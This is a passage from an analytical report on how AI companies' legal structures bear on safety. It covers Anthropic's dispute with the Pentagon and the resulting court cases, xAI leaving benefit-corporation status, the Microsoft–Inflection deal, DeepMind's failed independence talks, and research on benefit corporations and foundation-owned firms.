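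### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

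In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Over the winter Amodei argued by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

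At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th. If the company still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, using a power Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

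Amodei announced on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

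### What the refusal cost and what explains it

Anthropic risked losing more than the contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or almost $200 million a day. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and investors raised similar concerns.

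The refusal can also be seen in a less flattering way. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most restrictions, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Its main objection to autonomous weapons was that the product was not ready, which any careful manufacturer might say. A public stand can also help a company recruit, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Amodei was still exchanging draft contract language with Michael on 4 March, when Michael wrote that they were "very close", so the company may have been willing to compromise.

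These points make the decision look less selfless, but they do not fully explain it. Hegseth had stated the threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, so Anthropic could not have thought it was risking only one contract. Accepting would have been easy, and at least two rivals did. The refusal is better evidence than any company document that Anthropic's leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle.

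Anthropic's legal form is harder to credit with the decision. Amodei conducted the negotiations and issued the statement, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, attended the meeting with Hegseth. The court's statement of the facts mentions neither the board nor the trust. They may have backed Amodei in private, or he may only have kept them informed.

An ordinary board could also have defended the refusal as good for shareholders, by arguing that a mistaken killing would damage the company or that staff might leave. PBC status gave firmer support to Anthropic's stated reason, that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But OpenAI Group signed, even though it is also a PBC and has a stricter rule for safety decisions. The beliefs of the people in charge seem to explain the companies' different decisions better than their charters do.

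The form may still have helped by giving those people more freedom to act on their beliefs. Investors who feared losing billions could not easily have replaced most of Anthropic's board, so Amodei had less to fear from them than the head of an ordinary company would. But neither a public benefit charter nor a trust protects a company from the government, which was the source of the pressure in this case, and Anthropic had to go to court like any other company.

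### How the litigation stands

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March. The courts have since reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A statute on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
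| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Later position | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The government had justified its action in a four-page memo that complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. Although the government treated Anthropic as a possible saboteur, it had kept negotiating with the company and later discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other companies.

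The judges in Washington were more deferential to the government. They refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, government lawyer Sharon Swingle argued that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

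The majority accepted in September that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

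If the majority's reasoning stands, a safety restriction that an AI supplier openly places on the use of its models can count as a reason to blacklist the supplier. Anthropic similarly warned in its request for a rehearing that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

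MeriTalk reported in April that the split meant Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. Lin's August judgment did not end the exclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quoted Michael insisting afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

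### What Anthropic tells investors

By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, it had shown investors that acting on its principles could be expensive. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus has a section headed "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits" and two on the supply-chain designation, so shareholders had some warning that the company may forgo profit and that its positions can provoke the government. But he thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

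Companies usually have a legal reason to overstate risks in a prospectus, because investors may sue over a risk the company left out. If Anthropic expected to give up a large part of its profits for safety, its lawyers would probably have wanted the prospectus to say so prominently. The muted treatment that Mowshowitz describes is therefore mild evidence that Anthropic expects these costs to be modest, though it could also just be salesmanship.

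The prospectus is consistent with the revised safety policy on slowing down. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. He also reports that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

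This plan leads towards the models that Anthropic has promised to delay. If Anthropic built a system that could replace its research staff while its nearest rival was six months behind, the policy would require it to hold the system back until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained. But its lead would shrink with every month it waited, and the promise would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed that the lead was significant. The promise could give Anthropic a few months for safety work, which might be very valuable, but it could not make the company give up first place permanently.

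### The trust's record

Neither the court's statement of facts in the Pentagon case nor the safety policy's changelog records the trust removing a director, blocking a decision or disagreeing with management. The absence of such records is weak evidence about whether the trust matters.

Influence of this kind would mostly be invisible to the public. Trustees can object in a private briefing, and a director who wants to keep their seat may change their vote without being threatened. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had requested delays. Without a similar trial, any such requests by Anthropic's trustees could easily have stayed private.

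The trust has also had few formal chances to withhold approval, since most Risk Reports do not need it. Two months after the February rewrite, Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings for them. The trustees may have asked for these powers, or management may have offered them to answer its critics.

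However, a trust that did nothing would leave the same lack of evidence, and some of what is known about this one is not encouraging. It left a board seat empty for more than four months in 2026. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but none of the four trustees serving in October was known mainly for work on AI safety.

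Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic went ahead with a dangerous model largely because its rivals had similar ones. The trustees would then have to approve or reject the Risk Report, although the policy does not require the company to publish the trustees' decision.

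## xAI, Inflection AI and DeepMind: protections dropped, bypassed or refused

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept special legal structures through years of commercial pressure, though both have altered them. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status after about a year. Inflection AI remained a separate company, but Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its models. DeepMind's founders spent years asking its owner, Google, for a more independent structure, and Google refused.

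### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. It amended its charter in April to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and amended it again in May 2024 to stop being one. These dates come from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which drew on research by the legal group LASST.

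According to Gizmodo, the purpose stated in xAI's filing was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", which repeats Nevada's definition of the general benefit that every benefit corporation must pursue. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave a different purpose, to advance scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe, but neither version mentions AI safety.

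xAI dropped the status while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission, and for more than a year hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed. When xAI itself sued OpenAI in November 2024, it told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) still named it as a PBC on 5 May 2025, and that month Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called it "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk". CNBC broke the news in August. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarised CNBC's report, even Toberoff appeared to be unaware of the change.

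### How a Nevada company leaves

Nevada's *Chapter 78B* requires directors of a benefit corporation to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community, the environment, the company's own long-term interests and its public benefit. They do not have to put any of these first unless the company has stated in its charter that it will prioritize a specific benefit. The company must also post a yearly report on its website. The report assesses the company against an outside standard and gives the board's opinion on whether the company failed to pursue its purpose.

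xAI delivered no annual reports, according to MediaPost. Nevada generally wants the report within 120 days of the end of the company's financial year. If xAI used the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, and it gave up the status the following month.

A Nevada company gives up benefit corporation status by deleting the statement in its charter that it is a benefit corporation. Holders of two-thirds of every class of shares must approve, including classes that normally have no vote. This is stricter than Delaware's rule, which lets a simple majority end PBC status. If xAI followed the law, its larger investors probably knew about the change even though the public did not. Nevada's benefit corporation law does not require a company to announce the change, but the amended charter was on file with Nevada's secretary of state, where anyone could find it.

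Few people could have sued to enforce the company's public benefit duties while the status lasted. Nevada limits such lawsuits to the company itself, its directors, holders of at least 2% of a class of shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the charter or bylaws authorise. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2025 that Nevada's attorney general could sue a benefit corporation that drifted from its mission, but Nevada's benefit corporation chapter gives the attorney general no such right. Even a successful plaintiff could not have won damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit.

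CNBC noted that a month after dropping its benefit corporation status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By August 2025, the pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised were still missing. Keeping the status might not have changed anything, because directors would have had to consider the local environment but could still have started the turbines. The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which applies to companies of every legal form.

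xAI lacked an independent party whose consent it needed before it could leave. A stronger charter could have supplied one quite easily. Nevada gives every class of shares its own vote on leaving, so xAI could have issued a single share of a separate class to an outside safety organisation, and that organisation could then have blocked the change. The charter could also have let the organisation sue, and it could have named AI safety as the benefit that came first. But xAI's founder and early investors would have had to want such a restriction on themselves, and they chose the weakest version that the law offered.

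### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. Recent share sales had valued SpaceX alone at about $1 trillion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*, which leaves about $250 billion for xAI. That is slightly more than the roughly $230 billion valuation from an earlier xAI funding round. xAI had already bought the social network X in March 2025. The merger agreement, SpaceX's *Exhibit 2.1*, put xAI's business into a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary. It also shows that xAI's board had one director at the time.

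If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended that status would have needed the same two-thirds vote of every class. Its investors might well have approved, since they were exchanging their shares for a stake in SpaceX. An outside organisation with its own class of share could have blocked the merger, or demanded that the AI business keep its public purpose under the new owner.

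Keeping xAI's public benefit status inside SpaceX would have been less useful without such an organisation. SpaceX would have been xAI's only shareholder, and other investors could have sued over the public benefit only if they together owned at least 5% of SpaceX, a stake worth about $62 billion at the merger valuation.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June for its stock market listing, describes a Texas corporation that Musk controls. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Much like Anthropic's founders, Musk can therefore hold back a dangerous model without worrying that investors will replace him. But Anthropic's founders share power with a trust that elects most of the directors, and SpaceX's filing gives no outside body a similar role.

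Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court in 2026 whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too.

The company renamed itself SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

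### Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI

Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, described itself as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of Inflection's 70 employees. That week Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that Microsoft would also pay the company.

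Microsoft paid about $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and around $30 million for Inflection's agreement to waive any legal rights over the mass hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Microsoft did not formally buy any of Inflection's assets, and the licence let Inflection keep using the models and license them to others. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that the departing staff joined a new division, Microsoft AI, and that Inflection shifted its focus from consumers to large corporate customers.

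Inflection's directors had to weigh the public benefit against profit, but that duty covered only how they ran Inflection. When Suleyman and his colleagues moved to Microsoft, they joined an ordinary corporation, whose directors have no such duty. Suleyman may have cared about safety just as much in his new job, but Inflection's charter did not require Microsoft to listen to him.

The models were in much the same position, because a licence binds the buyer only to the terms in the contract. Inflection could have asked Microsoft to promise, for example, to test each model for dangerous abilities before offering it to customers. But Inflection would have had to enforce that promise itself, and it had few AI researchers left who could spot a breach.

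Inflection's directors still had to balance the three interests when they approved the deal. Their decision would have been easy to defend. Most of the staff were leaving, and the company planned to use the licence fee to give investors a modest return, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Any director who was about to take a job at Microsoft had a personal interest and would have lost the safe harbour for that vote. But only stockholders could have sued over the balancing duty, and they had little reason to, since they were getting money out of a company that had just lost its team.

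There is no public evidence that Microsoft handled the technology less carefully than Inflection would have. But a company with a dangerous model and a strict charter could lose its technology in the same way. Some experts thought the deal might attract antitrust regulators, but those regulators assess harm to competition, so they would have had little reason to protect Inflection's public benefit.

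A stronger charter could have controlled part of the transaction by requiring an independent body to approve any licence of the company's best models and any waiver of its rights against a competitor that hired its staff. The charter would have to cover licences explicitly, because a company that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its models. A rule like Nevada's, which requires a two-thirds vote before a benefit corporation disposes of nearly all its property outside the normal course of business, might not apply. Anthropic's trust gets notice of some model transfers but can't veto them.

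No charter could have made Inflection's staff stay. Microsoft had made a similar offer to OpenAI's employees four months earlier, during the revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal. Inflection's directors could have turned down the $650 million and kept all their legal rights, but the company might then have had some good models and hardly anyone left to improve them. A safety duty that covered the staff as well as the company would also have to apply to their new employer, and only a law or regulation could do that reliably.

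### DeepMind asks for independence

Suleyman had earlier co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. Google bought it in January 2014, and press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million.

DeepMind's leaders then negotiated with Google for years over greater independence. They thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 21 May 2021, which Slashdot quoted. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, describes two of the options they proposed:

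- a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company in which Google no longer owned everything;
- a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use.

The nonprofit structure would have protected DeepMind's mission more directly, because no owner could have claimed the profits. A spin-out would have given DeepMind shareholders besides Google, but those shareholders might have wanted profit just as much. The spin-out's effect on safety would have depended on who chose the directors.

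In late April 2021, seven years after the sale, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. Google reportedly thought a nonprofit structure made no sense after it had put so much money into the laboratory. The objection was commercially reasonable, since Google had bought DeepMind, paid its researchers and supplied its computers, and the founders were asking it to give up control of the results. An independent DeepMind would also have needed a lot of money from other sources, and donations had not been enough for OpenAI.

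Google planned to have an ethics board, staffed mostly by its own executives, review DeepMind's work. Senior executives can get information quickly and may stop a project that would embarrass the company or hurt people. But they work for the business that would profit from the project, and Google's management can overrule or replace them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has a chair from outside the company's board.

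No one other than Google had a legal right to veto decisions about DeepMind. A stronger charter alone would not have been enough, since a sole owner can normally replace a subsidiary's directors and rewrite its charter. An outside body would have needed a special share that Google could not cancel, or a contract that the body could enforce against Google in court.

The founders had the best chance of getting such terms before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Facebook had reportedly held talks about buying DeepMind in 2013, so Google may have had reason to make concessions. After the sale, the founders' main leverage was that they and their researchers might leave. That would have hurt Google, but Google would still have owned everything DeepMind had built up to then.

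In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The Future of Life Institute lists the merged unit, Google DeepMind, as part of a for-profit company in its 2026 index. The merger would make a later separation much harder, because Google would now have to give up control of the laboratory that builds its main AI models.

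## Evidence from benefit corporations and foundation-owned firms in other industries

AI companies have used these legal forms for only a few years, but other businesses have used them for longer. Maryland passed the first American benefit corporation law in 2010, and foundations have controlled some of Denmark's largest companies for generations. Researchers have mostly measured these companies' disclosure, funding and survival, and seldom the harm they do to outsiders, so the results bear on AI safety only indirectly.

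### Required reports that few companies published

*Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* (Plerhoples, 2014) counted 55 companies that became PBCs in the first three months of Delaware's law. Thousands more followed across the country, but The Conference Board's *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (2020) concludes that the laws serve a subset of firms and fall short of their promise to transform business. NYU Law's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) says that American legislation on such companies reached a plateau in 2025.

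Supporters of the benefit corporation say that it makes companies more transparent, mainly because most states require a public report on the benefit. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) checked how many companies had published one. In July 2014, Murray looked for every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. He found 123, of which 100 were still active. He searched the sites of the 76 with websites and wrote to the other 24, contacting them all within a week so that word would not spread and prompt companies to rush out reports.

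Only 8% of the companies had a report, whereas Murray had expected between 30% and 60%. Of the 24 companies without a website, 22 never answered and two admitted they had not produced a report. Excluding the 22 that never answered raises the rate only to about 10%.

Many of these companies were tiny and new. One told Murray it had not written a report because it was still in a pilot phase without revenue, although the law made no exception for such companies. None of the four states set an express penalty for failing to report. Murray thought compliance was already improving as people in the field heard about his results.

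xAI delivered no report during its year as a Nevada benefit corporation, and the omission drew little attention, although a famous AI company would find it harder to skip a report unnoticed. Murray's method would not work in Delaware, where a PBC has to provide its statement only to stockholders.

### What investors thought of the form

Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) studied whether investors would fund companies that might not maximise profit in *The Future or Fancy?*. They found 295 PBCs on Delaware's list that had raised money between 2013 and 2019, in 707 funding rounds totalling more than $2.5 billion. They left out Laureate Education, a listed company that had raised several billion dollars by itself.

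Most of the money came from ordinary venture capital. Nine of the ten investors whose deals had the highest total funding were conventional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Dorff and colleagues compared these deals with almost 22,000 investments that the same firms had made in other companies. The table gives the median deal size.

| Funding stage | PBCs | Other companies |
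|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still raised less after the researchers adjusted for the company's age, industry, funding stage and the year. This does not prove that investors were reluctant to fund PBCs, because founders who choose the form may also prefer to grow slowly. But the comparison includes only investors that had backed at least one PBC, so it leaves out any that avoided the form altogether and may understate investors' reluctance.

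AI companies have not had this problem. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, more than fifty times what all 295 companies raised in seven years. Dorff and colleagues suggest that shareholders trust a PBC not to favour its public purpose too much because they have the same powers in it as in any other corporation. This explanation should worry anyone relying on the form for safety.

### What the charters promise

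If a charter states the public benefit vaguely, it is hard to show that the company has neglected it. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the purposes of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague to enforce. For example, the insurer Lemonade wanted to be "the world's most loved insurance company". Veeva, a software company, included its principle of doing the right thing, along with making its customers' industries more productive.

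Only one purpose in the sample seemed objectively measurable. It committed MPower, the student lender in Delaware's first ruling on PBC directors, to lending to students from low-income backgrounds. A measurable purpose helps only if someone with the right to sue cares about it, and MPower's stockholders were suing over the price of their shares.

Fisch and Solomon recommend that a charter name one main purpose, rank its goals in case they conflict, and state them in terms that outsiders can check, such as fewer workplace accidents or net-zero carbon emissions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's purposes, which concern the benefit of humanity, do not meet this standard. An AI company would struggle to do much better, because a specific limit on what a model may do can become obsolete within a year. It could more easily commit to a process, such as having an outside laboratory test every model before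 release.

*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) provides the most direct comparison with ordinary firms. Dammann collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever listed their shares by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses. For each of the 17 with financial data, he selected 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

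| Feature | Listed PBCs that had it |
|---|---|
| More than a majority vote needed to drop PBC status | 4 of 19 |
| Share classes with unequal votes | 9 of 19 |
| At least one of the above | 11 of 19 |
| Certification by B Lab, for the company or its operating subsidiaries | 12 of 19 |
| Charter terms that make it easier for shareholders to enforce the benefit in court | None |

Of the 15 companies that did not protect their PBC status, 13 required a special majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers clearly knew how to write such a clause. The PBCs restricted shareholder lawsuits as much as ordinary companies did. Their boards and ratings for social and environmental conduct were essentially indistinguishable from those of ordinary companies.

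With only 19 companies, Dammann could easily have missed a modest difference, and those ratings do not measure anything like the danger of an AI model. He reads the results more hopefully than critics would, because 16 of the 19 used at least one of special voting rules, unequal shares or certification, and companies whose law firms had handled earlier PBC listings wrote stronger charters. He therefore advises lawmakers to wait while companies experiment. That advice suits shoe companies and insurers better than it suits AI developers, whose failed experiments could hurt many people.

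Unequal voting rights also protect a mission only while the people with the extra votes believe in it. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had no such voting structure when it went public in 2015. It was a certified B Corp and had said it intended to become a PBC. Fisch and Solomon recount that after several weak quarters, an activist investor bought shares, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company laid off 8% of its staff and gave up its certification. Anthropic's share classes would make it very hard for an activist investor to force changes like these.

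### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation, or enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that controls a business. It has no owners or members, and a founder who donates shares to it cannot take them back, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023). Industrial foundations are the established type of organization most similar to the OpenAI Foundation.

*Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) lists Bosch, Rolex, Carlsberg and India's Tata Group among foundation-owned companies. It estimates that such companies make up 40% to 50% of the Danish stock market by value, compared with about 20% in Sweden and 5% in Switzerland. Danish founders could once avoid wealth taxes by donating their shares, and Danish law lets foundations own businesses with few exceptions, whereas American law restricts the practice. Denmark also has little corruption, which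 matters because no outside owner oversees a foundation's board.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether foundations take a longer view than other owners. It compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with roughly 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012, excluding financial companies and very small firms.

| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
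|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money rather than debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, where 1 is highest | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |

The firms differed greatly in size, so the researchers adjusted for assets, staff, profits and industry. Foundation-owned firms still relied less on debt, by 11 percentage points, and their largest owner's stake changed less over time. The adjusted difference was only about 0.01 on an index that combined nine measures of investment, employment and finance. That is too small to support a claim that foundations make companies behave very differently from day to day.

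Family firms are a fairer comparison because they also have a committed owner. Foundation-owned firms still had more stable ownership and less debt than family firms, but Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two types closed or disappeared in a merger. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a patient owner of any kind.

Foundation boards also cared about profit. In normal years, fewer managers left foundation-owned firms than similar firms with other owners. After a year of losses, this difference disappeared, and foundation-owned firms lost more managers than family firms did. Thomsen and Kavadis conclude from the wider research that a company can be efficient without an owner who personally profits from it. The foundation still needs dividends to pay for its grants, so it has a reason to want the business to do well.

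### The foundations that failed

Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already successful, and Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gap in survival rates.

The age at which companies are transferred to foundations could in principle account for the entire difference in survival between foundation-owned companies and others. Suppose that of 1,000 new companies, 250 last 20 years and 100 last 40 years, regardless of who owns them. A new company's chance of reaching 40 is then 10%. If some founders transfer their companies to foundations, but only when the companies are 20 years old, 40% of those companies will reach 40, because they had already survived the riskiest years. Foundation ownership would appear to quadruple a company's chance of reaching 40 even though it had no effect.

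The study also began with the foundations that existed in 2003, so its sample leaves out any that had already ruined their only company and closed, or had sold their company and turned to ordinary charity. Adjusting for the size and profits of the survivors cannot correct for these omissions. Founders who give up a fortune to preserve a company may also have run it cautiously before the gift, so their character may explain some of what the study attributes to ownership.

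Foundations paid for some of this research. In their *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the 2018 study. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, and their less flattering results suggest that they were independent in practice. Thomsen later received about 1 million Danish kroner for further work, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020). Studies by researchers without such ties would still be useful.

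### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company through an investment company, Novo Holdings, but casts about 77% of the votes. Most of those votes come from unlisted A shares, which each carry ten times as many votes as a publicly traded B share. The foundation's rules forbid it to sell the A shares. The OpenAI Foundation had a similar economic stake after the 2025 restructuring, but that foundation's board can give up the special stock that lets it choose directors.

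The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of Novo Nordisk to change the company's board in 2025. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. In October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how quickly and how far to change the board. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to replace Lund.

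Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the foundation did not have to reverse its decision. It had enough votes and did not need new funding from investors who might object. Novo Nordisk's researchers also could not all move to a rival that already had a licence to the company's drugs.

But Novo Nordisk's foundation intervened because it wanted the business to recover and thought the board had been too slow to respond to competition. A nonprofit owner with firm control can speed a company up as easily as it can slow it down. Which it does depends on its purpose and the people who run it.

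The foundation also does not have to decide alone whether a new drug is safe. Regulators require years of trials and must approve the drug before the company can sell it, so they can still refuse if the company's directors become overconfident. We therefore cannot judge from a drug company's safety record how well its owner would do as the main safeguard, which is the role OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are meant to fill when the law does not require approval.

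### Ben & Jerry's and its separate board

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, had a social mission long before PBCs existed and gave 7.5% of its pretax profits to charity. Unilever, a multinational maker of food and household goods, bought it in 2000. The founders later said their legal duty to shareholders had forced the sale, but Fisch and Solomon note that this is disputed. The founders did not hold a majority of the votes, so they could not have blocked a takeover anyway.

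By 2015 Unilever's donation to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was $2.8 million, or about half a percent of Ben & Jerry's revenue. Fisch and Solomon question whether the old commitment to donate 7.5% of profits had survived. It may have, because 7.5% of profits would equal half a percent of revenue if the company's profit margin were just under 7%.

The 2000 merger agreement with Unilever gave Ben & Jerry's an unusual protection, a separate board with primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Most of the board's members would choose their own successors. Unilever took primary responsibility for finance and operations and could appoint the chief executive. The arrangement worked only as long as the board and Unilever could agree on who had authority over which decisions.

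In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who planned to keep selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in federal court in New York, arguing that the sale overrode the board's authority over the mission. Unilever regarded the sale as an operating decision.

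Unilever had already completed the sale when the board sued. About seven weeks later, in August 2022, Judge Andrew Carter declined to block it while the case continued, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December on confidential terms, so the court never ruled on who had the authority to decide on the sale.

Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of breaking the settlement by stopping it from speaking publicly in support of Palestinian refugees, and later of removing its chief executive, David Stever, without properly consulting the board. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost the independence the agreement promised. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and Magnum announced a nine-year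 term limit for Ben & Jerry's board that would make the chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to stay.

The board had more power than DeepMind's founders ever obtained from Google, because it had a contract that it could ask a judge to enforce. The board could use the contract to embarrass Unilever and win a settlement. But it did not control the company's money, chief executive or assets, and Unilever could act before any dispute was resolved.

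That order of events would be disastrous for an AI company. A judge can sometimes undo the sale of an ice cream business, but once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can collect all the copies. An independent safety board inside a larger company would need the right to approve a release in advance, a say over its own membership rules that the parent could not change, and a fast way to get a court order. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the first of these, at least on the stronger reading of its powers.

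### Why AI is a harder test

Most industrial foundations exist above all to preserve a company, according to Thomsen and colleagues. A foundation with that aim has good reason to avoid debt, keep experienced managers and refuse to sell. OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, by contrast, could in an extreme case mean closing its business, as Helen Toner reportedly argued in 2023. Evidence that foundations keep companies alive does not show that they would be willing to close one.

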